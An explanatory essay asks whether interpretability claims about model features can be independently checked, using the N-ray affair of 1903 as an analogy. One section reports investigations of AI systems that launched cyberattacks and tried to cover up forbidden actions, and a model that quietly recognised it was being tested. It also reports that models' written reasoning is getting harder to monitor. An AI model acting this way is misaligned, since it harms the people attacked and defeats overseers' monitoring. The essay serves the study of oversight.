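# Can independent replication check interpretability findings that rest on one lab's tools and one confirming judge?

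## Model features, the tools that find them and the question of checking

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model computes between its input and its output. They often report "features", which are patterns inside the model that they match with a concept, such as French text or a mention of a dog. Often one laboratory owns the model, built the tool that found the feature and chose the judge that confirmed it. Can anyone outside that laboratory check the finding?

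A similar difficulty arose in physics with N-rays, a form of radiation that French physicists reported in 1903 but outsiders could not reproduce. The strength of the comparison depends on what a feature is and how researchers come to report one.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word or part of a word, a layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In large models, an activation contains thousands of numbers. In the simplest picture, each number is the output of one unit, or neuron.

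Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts as a major challenge for the field. It defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "mentions a dog" is (0.8, −0.6). A French sentence with a dog in it might carry the French feature at strength 2 and the dog feature at strength 1. The activation is then

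2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0)

Neither neuron on its own represents "French" or "dog". We can read the French feature back by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the French direction and adding the results, which gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same calculation with the dog direction gives 1.0. Both answers are right because the two directions are at right angles.

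Many researchers think that models represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose French is at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and questions at (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers it exactly. A text with French at strength 2 and a dog at strength 1 has the activation (1.5, 0.87), and the same readout returns 1.5 for French and 0 for dogs, even though the dog contributed to the activation. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no readout can distinguish that text from one with none of them.

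What a researcher sees depends on the method of reading even when the directions are known, and in a real model nobody knows them in advance.

### Finding, labelling and testing a feature

The most common tool for estimating the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

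Here d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary directions, z₁ to zₘ are the strengths of the features in this activation (nearly all of them zero), and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the network that computes the strengths, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

(distance between activation and reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

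Neither term in the training objective refers to concepts or measures whether the model itself uses a direction. An SAE can therefore score well on this objective and still divide the activation differently from the way the model does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, accordingly treats recovery of a model's real structure as a separate outcome from a good score.

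A dictionary entry also comes without a name, so a person or a language model reads texts that activate it strongly and writes a short description as its label. This label is a hypothesis that may prove wrong on further texts.

To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers use an intervention. They change the activation while the model runs and record how the output changes. In the two-neuron example, removing the dog feature means subtracting (0.8, −0.6) from (2.0, 1.0), so the later layers receive (1.2, 1.6). A common variant, activation patching, takes three runs. The model first answers a clean prompt correctly, then answers a corrupted prompt incorrectly, then processes the corrupted prompt again with selected activations copied from the clean run. If the right answer returns, the copied activations carried something that the answer can depend on.

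Some newer tools don't use a learned dictionary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, interprets an activation by estimating which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Verbalizers, another recent tool, are language models trained to describe an activation in words.

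### What "one lab's tooling" covers

Shi and colleagues point out that repeating a measurement of this kind requires the model, the dictionary or lens, the data and the evaluation procedure. A laboratory that studies its own commercial model may hold all four.

An outsider first needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to compute any activations, and then needs the dictionary. With the weights, an outsider could in principle train a new dictionary, but this can take a lot of computing. Gemma Scope, an openly released suite of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

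A finding also depends on the prompts. In the J-lens study, the researchers obtained the activation pattern for a concept by asking the model to talk about that concept and subtracting the average pattern for a hundred others. Different wording, or a different hundred concepts, could yield a somewhat different pattern. Finally, a finding depends on the evaluation set, which determines what counts as success, and on the judge, the person or language model that labels a feature or decides whether a claimed observation holds. Even when a paper describes all of this carefully, readers can still be unable to run any of it.

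Anthropic ran the J-lens interventions on proprietary versions of its models and published the report itself. Shi and colleagues, surveying the field in September 2026, identified no replication. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code and ready-made lenses for an improved version of the method, along with a public demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report verbalizer results on three Claude models and release training code and trained verbalizers for open models. Outsiders can use these releases to test whether the methods work on open models such as Qwen, but not whether a particular statement about Claude is true.

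Research on open models avoids this problem. SAEBench, a public benchmark, trained more than 200 dictionaries on two small open models under a fixed protocol and released them, so a sceptic can rerun the comparison or change one step.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A report that researchers "found a feature for X" can mean any of three things:

- (a) This analysis returns this result.
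- (b) This model contains the feature and uses it.
- (c) Models in general have such features.

Claim (b) has two parts, and the second does not follow from the first, because a network can contain information without using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorize it. Shi and colleagues grade the evidence more finely, in six levels. At the lowest level, some method of reading the activation does better than a guess made without it. Near the top, changing the feature changes the model's behavior through the claimed pathway, and at the top, the explanation predicts effects that nobody used to build it.

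Claim (c) is a version of what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits (groups of connected features) recur across models and tasks. They treat the hypothesis as an open question.

The J-lens work makes claims at all three levels. Claim (a) is that the lens returns certain words for a certain activation. To test claim (b), the researchers used a task where the model had to name a member of a category, and replaced the part of the activation that the lens picks out with the corresponding part for another concept. The second concept then appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the activation instead. This is fairly strong evidence for the tested task in the tested models. However, the paper's title refers to "language models", which is claim (c), and a result from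 one company's models cannot establish that claim alone.

The gap between (a) and (b) is easiest to see where the right answer is known. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to squeeze 32 artificial features into 8 numbers. The network kept 22 features and dropped the other 10. In a network this small, the true directions of those 22 features can be read from the weights. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on the network's activations and looked for the entry closest to each true direction. Bal measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that line up and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted a value of 0.90 as a recovery.

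By that standard, a well-trained SAE and a degraded one both recovered all 22 features. But Bal also checked whether each matching entry became active when its feature was present. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 entries never did, compared with 17 in the degraded one. Some of these inactive entries matched their features with a cosine above 0.99.

Part of the explanation is that the network sometimes stores two features on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. A dictionary entry along that line matches both, because the usual score ignores the sign. But the SAE passes on only positive strengths, so the entry stays at zero when the feature pointing the other way appears. Anyone monitoring that entry would conclude that the feature was absent, even though pushing the activation along the entry could still steer the feature. In the degraded SAE, other entries also crowded the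 right one out of the small number that the SAE allows to be active at once.

"The SAE recovered 22 of 22 features" was therefore a true statement of type (a), and anyone who re-ran the code would get the same result. It did not show that the entries track what the network represents. Bal could see which step failed because the features were built in, but researchers have no such list of features for a production model. The figures also don't support a claim of type (c), because the number of dead matches ranged from 2 to 17 out of 22 depending on the quality of the SAE, and Bal presents them as a reference point for an easy case. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an old open language model, and found matches for only 7, of which 1 was dead. That agrees with the toy result, but seven matches are far too few to give a rate.

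Interventions can support an explanation of how a model works, but they do not prove it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues in which editing an activation along a chosen direction changed the model's answer as predicted, even though the explanation this seemed to confirm was wrong. The direction combined two parts: one that varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second, opening a route that the model did not use without the edit.

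### Why the question has become more pressing

For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team worked toward a complete account of how neural networks compute. On December 3, 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that over the past year it had shifted substantially toward work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

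One reason Lindsey gives is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it computes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The obvious alternative is to read activations directly. Lindsey also points to investigations of real misconduct by AI systems, including cyberattacks on actual people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

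In December 2025, Smith, with Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team, announced a turn similar to Anthropic's in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving practical problems. OpenAI also uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, in the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

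The change of purpose also changes which claim matters. A general theory of neural networks needs claim (c), which researchers anywhere can work on with open models. An inquiry into why one commercial model attacked a server needs claim (b) about that model, and experiments on Qwen will not settle it. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used verbalizers in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and reported signs that the model had recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. They supported this finding with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts, but the same team ran those checks, on a model whose weights Anthropic has not released.

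## What happened with N-rays

In the spring of 1903, René Blondlot, a professor of physics at the University of Nancy in eastern France, reported a new kind of invisible radiation. He was an experienced experimenter who had measured the speed of radio waves and won two prizes from the Academy of Sciences in Paris. His claim seemed plausible at the time because physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and many expected more such discoveries.

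### The claim and the detector

According to Martins's *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot*, a history based on the original papers, Blondlot came to N-rays while studying whether X-rays are polarized, meaning that their vibrations have a preferred direction. His detector was a tiny electric spark between two metal points, which was supposed to brighten when rays fell on it, and he judged the brightness by eye.

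He then put a quartz prism in the beam and moved the spark off to one side. The spark seemed brighter with the prism in place and dimmer without it, as if the prism had bent the rays toward the spark. Other physicists had tried and failed to bend X-rays, so Blondlot concluded that these rays were something else. In May he named them after Nancy.

As controls, Blondlot also turned the prism the other way and then replaced it with a flat quartz plate. The spark did not brighten in either case. Martins finds no obvious error of method in these papers, but Blondlot knew each time which arrangement he was looking at.

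Over the following months, Blondlot reported N-rays from gas lamps, hot metal and the sun. He also found other detectors. The most popular was a patch of calcium sulphide, which glows faintly for a while after exposure to light. As before, an observer sat in a dark room and judged whether a very dim light had become slightly brighter. Blondlot told visitors to look at the light without fixing their attention on it. In November 1903 he wrote that some people saw the change at once while others needed practice.

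Otto Lummer, a German physicist, soon offered an explanation that did not involve N-rays. In near-darkness, the center of the retina is less sensitive than the region around it. If the eye drifts a little, the image of a faint spot can move from the center to that region, and the spot seems to brighten although its light has not changed.

The agreement between Blondlot's measurements impressed some physicists more than the glimmers did. In January 1904 he used an aluminium prism to separate the rays from one lamp into eight kinds, and measured how strongly aluminium bent each kind. He then repeated the measurement with an aluminium lens at three distances. For one kind of ray, the prism gave a refractive index of 1.68 and the lens gave 1.67, 1.66 and 1.67. John Burke, a Cambridge physicist who had looked for the rays and seen nothing, wrote that such measurements left him little doubt that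 the effect was objective.

A Canadian physicist, C. Schenck, then checked the geometry. Blondlot described the rays passing through a slit 5 mm wide, 14 cm from the lamp. Even from a very thin lamp filament, such a beam spreads by 5/140 of a radian, or about 2 degrees. Two of Blondlot's eight rays left the prism only 1.5 degrees apart, so they would have overlapped and he could not have distinguished them. His readings agreed with one another, but the apparatus as he described it could not have produced them. According to Martins, Blondlot never answered Schenck's objection.

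### Photographs as objective proof

In February 1904 Blondlot published photographic evidence, which did not depend on anyone's eyes. N-rays had no direct effect on a photographic plate, but if they brightened a spark, the spark should leave a darker spot on the negative. He photographed the spark on both halves of one plate, blocking the rays with lead and wet paper for one half and letting them reach the spark for the other. To even out the spark's flickering, he moved the plate by hand every five seconds, alternating between the halves until each had received ten exposures. He did this 40 times with various sources, and in 39 cases the half exposed with N-rays came out darker.

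The mathematician Henri Poincaré visited Nancy and saw no effect, but he found the photographs conclusive. They are the hardest evidence for N-rays to dismiss because suggestion can't alter a photograph, though a photograph can accurately record a change that something other than N-rays caused.

Two physicists in Indiana found such a cause by accident. Ramsey and Haseman, in *An Investigation of N-Rays*, describe some months of failed attempts, by eye and by photography. Then one day the spark dimmed when they swung a lead screen into the path of the rays and brightened when they swung it out, as they had hoped. They changed the apparatus a little and the effect reversed. Then they noticed that the sound of the induction coil driving the spark changed along with the brightness. The swinging screen was tilting the wooden table slightly, which altered the coil. If they had stopped at the first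 result, they could have published a real, repeatable change in brightness as a confirmation of N-rays.

Burke also repeated the photographic experiment, and his two spots always came out equal. He suspected that the metal screen disturbed the spark electrically. Blondlot had a fair answer. He had compared lead with zinc, and paper soaked in pure water with paper soaked in salt water. In each pair, only the second was supposed to let N-rays through. An electrical disturbance should have been much the same for both, but he still found a difference.

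### Who saw the rays and who did not

Many scientists reported seeing N-rays, although the simple version of the story has one deluded man in Nancy seeing what nobody else could. The usual figures, from a 1977 article by Robert Lagemann, are about 120 scientists and 300 papers. Other counts are lower. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. Most of the articles in George Stradling's month-by-month tally from 1907, which Martins reprints, supported the rays. It adds up to 122 in favor and 49 against.

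Many of the supporters were Blondlot's colleagues. Augustin Charpentier, a medical physicist at Nancy, reported that the human body emits N-rays, especially from nerves and contracted muscles. Confirmations also came from Paris, Dijon and Marseille. Jean Becquerel, son of the discoverer of radioactivity, published ten papers in three months, including one reporting that metals stopped transmitting the rays after he treated them with chloroform. In England, two doctors wrote to *The Lancet* to confirm Charpentier's results, and the editor added that he had confirmed them too. In Ireland, F. E. Hackett repeated several of the main experiments and measured the change in brightness. Some supporters had learned to see the effect from Blondlot. Becquerel, for example, began his research after visiting Nancy. Others, so far as the record shows, had only read about it.

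At a meeting in Berlin in September 1903, before anyone except Blondlot had published on N-rays, Heinrich Rubens said he had spent a long time on the experiments without any result. Physicists from Bonn, Berlin and Giessen reported the same. In Britain, Lord Kelvin and William Crookes could not detect the rays either. Lummer and Rubens later repeated the photographic experiment and again found nothing.

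Supporters could blame all of this on the observer's eyes or lack of practice. In March 1904 Blondlot wrote that only three or four of his many visitors had been unable to see the effects. Outsiders were also reluctant to press their doubts. Ramsey and Haseman ended their paper by saying they were tempted to believe the French physicists had been misled, but could not think such eminent men would rush to publish without being certain.

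Enrico Salvioni, a physicist in Messina, started out convinced that N-rays existed. After much effort, he began to see bright points as he moved a thin glowing line along the beam, just as Blondlot had described. The more carefully he moved the line, the more points he found, until there were 50 or 60 within 20 cm. The points still appeared when he turned off the lamp, removed the lens, or blocked the beam with lead. This was a negative control, a run of the same procedure in a case where the effect cannot be present. Salvioni published it in July 1904, two months before the more famous control.

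### Wood's visit, test by test

Robert Wood, an American optics specialist, had also tried and failed to see the rays. In September 1904, encouraged by Rubens, he went to Nancy. His letter about the visit appeared in *Nature* on September 29, and Kook Science, a website on fringe science, reprints it in full. Wood named neither Blondlot nor the laboratory, but physicists knew whom he meant. He stayed about three hours and admitted that he had arrived in doubt.

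Wood's hosts first showed him a spark that was supposed to dim whenever someone put a hand in the path of the rays. He could see no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He suggested that they watch the screen and call out when he moved his hand into the path. Their answers were never correct. They reported the screen as alternately bright and dark while his hand was still, and when he moved it, their calls bore no relation to the movement. This was a fair test of whether the observers could see the change they claimed to see with their own equipment, but it could not show whether a weaker effect existed that nobody could see. Wood does not say how many trials he ran.

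Wood then looked at the photographs and watched his hosts make one. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25% from moment to moment. He also noted that the person moving the plate knew which half was receiving the rays, and might unintentionally hold it there a fraction of a second longer. An extra half-second in each of ten exposures would add up to 5 seconds in 50, or 10%. But Wood did not show that this error had occurred, and Poincaré replied that no such error could produce differences as clear as those on the plates.

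In the third demonstration, an aluminium prism was supposed to bend the rays and spread them into a spectrum. An observer located the rays by moving a thin glowing line sideways and noting where it brightened. Wood's hosts told him that moving the line less than 0.1 mm made a visible difference, although the slit that formed the beam was 2 or 3 mm wide. When he expressed surprise, they called this one of the astounding properties of the rays.

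Wood removed the prism in the dark. He wrote that the bright and dark places seemed to stay where they had been. Without a prism, nothing should have bent the rays to the side, so there should have been no pattern. The test therefore suggests that the readings did not depend on the prism, and the refractive indices that had impressed Burke came from readings of the same kind. An observer who remembered roughly where the bright places belonged could have kept finding them there. However, Wood describes this well-known test in a single sentence of his letter, without saying who was reading the positions, how closely they matched the earlier ones or whether he tried it more than once.

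In the next test, Wood asked his hosts to tell from the glowing line whether the prism's thin edge was on the left or the right, which determines the direction the rays would bend. Blondlot and the assistant were wrong in all three trials, and they blamed fatigue. Three trials are few, since someone guessing would miss all three one time in eight. But any working detector of N-rays should have easily distinguished the two positions. Resting and trying again would have checked whether fatigue was the cause, but Wood mentions no second attempt.

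The last demonstrations used a large steel file, because hardened steel was supposed to emit N-rays. Bringing it near some faintly glowing circles should have made them look sharper. Wood held the file behind his back and moved only his arm, and his host still described the circles changing. His host also said he could read the hands of a dimly lit clock when the file was near his eyes, but not when it was removed. Wood offered to hold the file himself, then secretly used a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and his host reported the same effect.

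This swap comes closest of all the tests to a modern negative control, because only the supposed source of the rays changed and the observer did not know. A defender of the Nancy theory could have objected that Wood's own arm was a source, since Charpentier had reported that contracted muscles emit N-rays. But if an arm was enough, the demonstration with the file had never been evidence that steel emits them.

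Wood concluded that the changes in brightness were "purely imaginary". To settle the matter, he proposed an experiment with two identical sealed aluminium screens, one containing wet paper, which was said to block the rays, and the other dry paper, which was not. One person would choose a screen for each photograph and record the choice, sometimes using the same screen several times in a row, while another person made the exposures without knowing which screen it was. He thought a dozen or so photographs would be enough, and that believers and doubters should do the work together.

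### What the letter did and did not end

Supporters of N-rays had almost stopped publishing by August 1904, before Wood's letter appeared at the end of September. They published 17 papers in June, 10 in July and one in August. French scientists always published less in summer, but Martins calculates that the holidays would explain a drop of only about 40%. He points to Salvioni's papers, growing evidence that the eye alone could produce such effects, odd claims such as Becquerel's about chloroformed metals, and a campaign by Henri Piéron, a young psychologist who was an editor of the *Revue Scientifique*. Popular histories instead credit Wood with ending belief in N-rays. *September 1904*, a short account from the American Physical Society, says almost everyone abandoned them within months of his letter.

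Favorable reports also continued. *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* (Hines, 1996) quotes the historian Mary Jo Nye as finding that the French Academy received only one more confirming account in the following years, but Martins describes several. In November 1904, Blondlot answered Wood's criticism of the photographs. He attached a rotating drum that recorded the length of every exposure, and deliberately exposed the half without N-rays for about a second longer. The half with N-rays still came out darker in all 12 experiments.

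This answers Wood's objection about timing. But Martins mentions nothing that kept the people running the spark from knowing where the wet paper was, so it is not the experiment Wood had asked for. Piéron also proposed a blind test, with sealed boxes that contained either lead or hardened steel. According to The Spectator, Blondlot refused, saying the phenomena were too delicate for it, and left everyone to form their own opinion.

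The last favorable papers date from January 1906. One was by Éleuthère Mascart, a leading authority on optics, who had gone back to Nancy to repeat the prism experiment. Mascart, Blondlot, Blondlot's colleague Camille Gutton and the laboratory assistant took turns moving the glowing line and stopping where it brightened. They found four bright positions about 5 mm apart, and whenever two of them reported the same position, their readings agreed to within 2.4 mm. Sceptics replied that the later observers had picked up the positions from the earlier ones, perhaps by counting turns of the handle. Martins thinks this far-fetched. But all four used the same apparatus in the same place, and in Martins's account nobody removed the prism to see whether they would still agree.

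No one established why the photographs came out as they did. Martins argues that only fraud could explain them, but also that Blondlot's assistant could not have faked the later series. The tilting table in Indiana suggests that something in the apparatus, unrelated to N-rays, may instead have affected the spark. This remains a guess because no one ran the test that would have decided it.

### The assistant and the legend

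Wood gives few details about the removed prism in his letter, and later writers supplied them. In the APS version, Blondlot keeps seeing the spectrum. MIT Libraries (2011) adds that Wood put the prism in his pocket, which he does not mention in the letter. In *Historic Blunders*, from the British teachers' magazine Tes, it is the assistant who still sees the rays.

Many of these vivid details come from William Seabrook's 1941 biography of Wood, published 37 years after the visit. In Seabrook's account, the assistant becomes suspicious and asks to take the readings himself. Wood walks noisily toward the prism but leaves it alone, and the assistant announces that the spectrum has gone and that the American must have disturbed something. This is a good test because it shows an observer responding to his belief about the prism rather than to the prism itself, but Wood did not mention it in his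 1904 letter. Seabrook is also unreliable on the aftermath. He wrote that the exposure led to Blondlot's madness and death, but Blondlot taught until about 1910 and died in 1930 at 81, apparently still convinced that the rays were real.

In another account, the assistant caused the whole error by confirming every observation and so misleading Blondlot. Modern reference works usually cite a short 1978 note by the historian Spencer Weart for this idea, but Stradling had listed deception by the assistant among the possible explanations in 1907, and Lagemann developed it in 1977. Lagemann also suggested that the assistant, a man named Virtz, may have hoped for a share of another prize, because Blondlot had once shared a large cash prize with him.

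The evidence for this is thin. Wood's letter mentions the assistant only once, in the test of the prism's direction, a test that he and Blondlot both failed. Martins adds that Blondlot made many of the observations himself and did the calculations, so Virtz would have needed to know a good deal of physics to feed him consistent numbers. Martins also argues that Virtz could not have influenced the people who saw N-rays in Paris, and that Blondlot never blamed him, although a dishonest assistant would have been a convenient excuse.

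Nye's 1980 study explained the episode without blaming a single culprit. As Martins summarizes it, she pointed to the expectation of new rays after 1895, French pride, Nancy's rivalry with Paris, personal ambition and, in some cases, spiritualist beliefs. These pressures could have acted on many people at once, so they fit the large number of confirmations better than one man's dishonesty does. Martins objects that Marie and Pierre Curie worked under similar pressures and found radium. The pressures may therefore explain why people wanted to believe in N-rays, but not how the experiments made that belief possible.

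In *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore treated Wood's account as sceptically as others had treated Blondlot's. Martins shares some of this suspicion. Wood arrived with his mind largely made up and was the only witness to his own tricks, and historians have mostly taken his word for what happened. This is a reasonable complaint about Wood's letter, which reports a single visit. But it does little to weaken the case against N-rays, which also rests on Salvioni's controls, Schenck's geometry and the failures in Germany and Britain, none of which depend on Wood.

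The dispute also affects what the case can teach. If Virtz deceived Blondlot, replacing one bad witness would have solved the problem. If Wood's letter is broadly accurate, replacing him would not have been enough, because Blondlot himself could not tell when the rays were blocked, and honest people in other cities, working the same way, reported the same success. In the spark test, the observers called out "bright" and "dark" in turn rather than always confirming the effect, but their answers had no connection with what Wood was doing.

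### The argument from analogy

The N-ray affair suggests an argument against current claims about features in AI models. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. The people who observed N-rays knew what they were supposed to see.
2. The judges who confirmed the observations reported the effect whether or not its supposed cause was present.
3. Competent outsiders who built their own apparatus could not find the effect.
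4. Under these conditions, even a large number of positive reports gave little reason to believe in N-rays.
5. Researchers who report features in AI models work under the same conditions.
6. Their reports therefore deserve the same doubt.

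## What makes a replication independent and what its failure shows

Some physicists who repeated Blondlot's work confirmed N-rays and others failed to find them, so counting replications could not settle whether the rays existed. The confirmations were weak evidence because most of the people who reported them had, like Blondlot, watched a very faint light while knowing when it was supposed to brighten, which was the main weakness of his experiment.

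### Independence means sharing few sources of error

A second test is independent of the first to the extent that the causes of error in the first would not also make the second wrong. Suppose each test gives a false positive 10% of the time. If their errors have entirely separate causes, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If half of the false positives instead come from a cause the tests share, such as a badly chosen set of prompts, both will be wrong about 5% of the time, and adding more tests with the same prompts cannot bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 5%.

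For a claim about a model feature, the possible sources of error include the model, the code, the text used to fit the tool, the prompts, the scoring and the expectations of the researchers. Different kinds of repeat change different items on this list:

| Kind of repeat | What stays the same | Errors it can expose | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Code, model and data | Mistakes in reporting, results that vary by chance | (a) This analysis returns this result |
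| Fresh implementation | Method and model | Bugs, choices the paper does not mention | (a), more thoroughly |
| Same method on another model | Method | Results peculiar to one model | (c) Models in general have such features |
| Different method on the same model | Model | Results that the method itself produces | (b) This model contains the feature and uses it |

The last two rows test different things, so neither can replace the other. A method that produces a false pattern in one model may well produce it in every model, so success on ten models would not expose the problem. Using a different method on the original model could expose it, but could not show whether other models have the feature.

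Any of these repeats is also more useful when different people do it. A team that expects a result may look for bugs until the result appears and then stop. Ramsey and Haseman, by contrast, kept testing after their spark first dimmed as expected.

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens is a good case for applying these distinctions because several outsiders have tried it on open models. It improves on an older tool called the logit lens. The last step of a language model converts its final activation into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This often works in later layers, but earlier layers represent things differently, so the logit lens tends to return nonsense there.

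The J-lens adds a translation from the earlier layer to the final one. Gurnee and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the model on a passage of ordinary text and choose a layer.
2. Work out how a tiny change to each number in that layer's activation would change each number in the final activation, both at the same position in the text and at every later position. The resulting table of rates of change is called a Jacobian.
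3. Average these tables over all positions and over many passages. For Claude, the team used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. This gives one table, J, for the layer.
4. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step.

In symbols, where W is the model's own table for turning a final activation into word scores and "norm" is a rescaling that the model always applies:

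word scores = W × norm(J × h)

If we ignore the rescaling, each word has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the vector for "spider" is (3, −1) and the vector for "ant" is (1, 2). The activation (2, 1) then scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for "spider" and 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 for "ant", so "spider" comes first in the list. Researchers can also swap two concepts by measuring how strongly each direction is present and exchanging the two strengths, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

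The averaging in step 3 is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from the activation's effect in one passage. Counting later positions also matters. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later, so the J-lens can detect it where the logit lens would probably miss it.

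### What Anthropic reported about Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to define a "J-space" inside Claude, the set of activations that can be built by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. The team argues that it nevertheless works like the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many brain processes can use at once.

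Part of the evidence is that Claude can name a concept when it is in the J-space, as the swap experiment described earlier showed. Claude can also hold a concept there on request. When the researchers told it to focus on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the J-lens list.

Other experiments concern reasoning that Claude does not write down. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returns "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

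A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps of this kind worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, and in 76 of 192 trials overall.

The last property is selectivity. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The team concluded that Claude uses the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning but does not need it for more automatic processing.

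### Repeating the work on other models

Outsiders cannot re-run any of this work without Claude's weights. Anthropic has published many of the test prompts, but not the passages used to fit Claude's lenses, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face. The survey by Shi and colleagues found no replication, but there are partial ones, all on other models.

The least independent replication, *J-Space*, uses Anthropic's code, a ready-made lens and a version of Anthropic's spider example. It tests Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. "Spiders" came first in the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens returned "spider" only after layer 26. This shows that the code works on another model, but the test used a single prompt, and the author knew which word to look for.

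Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, ran a more informative test with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Their report is in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They made their own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, from 25 passages of 128 tokens. The small sample is probably not a serious weakness, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens made from only 10 passages beat the older methods.

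Some results carried over. The lens recovered the right concept in tests with several languages and tests with misspelled words, and the swaps also worked in the language tests. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak positive effect. Telling Qwen to hold something in mind had moderate success.

Nanda counts a test of word associations as a success despite its poor score. The test accepted only one correct word for each item, and when the team read through examples, related words ranked much higher than others. This judgment may well be right, but the team made it after seeing the results, and they knew what they hoped to find.

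Multi-step recall in Qwen, another apparent weak success, could be explained more simply. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If swapping "France" for another country changes the answer, the model may have worked out "France" first and then looked up its capital. But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may also overlap, so that changing one changes the other. Researchers can test these explanations by comparing the effect of swapping the intermediate concept, here the country, with that of swapping the answer directly. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests two separate steps. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, so overlap was enough to explain the result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require two steps.

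The team did not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results with Qwen. In Claude, the lens had shown a planned rhyme word and, in the right order, the intermediate results of a sum.

Nanda nevertheless writes that the team replicated the core claims. The successes support the claim that a J-lens can find meaningful words in Qwen's activations, and that changing them sometimes changes the output. They offer much less support for the claim that Qwen reasons with these representations. The experiments on multi-step recall, poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda found among the most persuasive evidence from Claude, did not replicate in Qwen.

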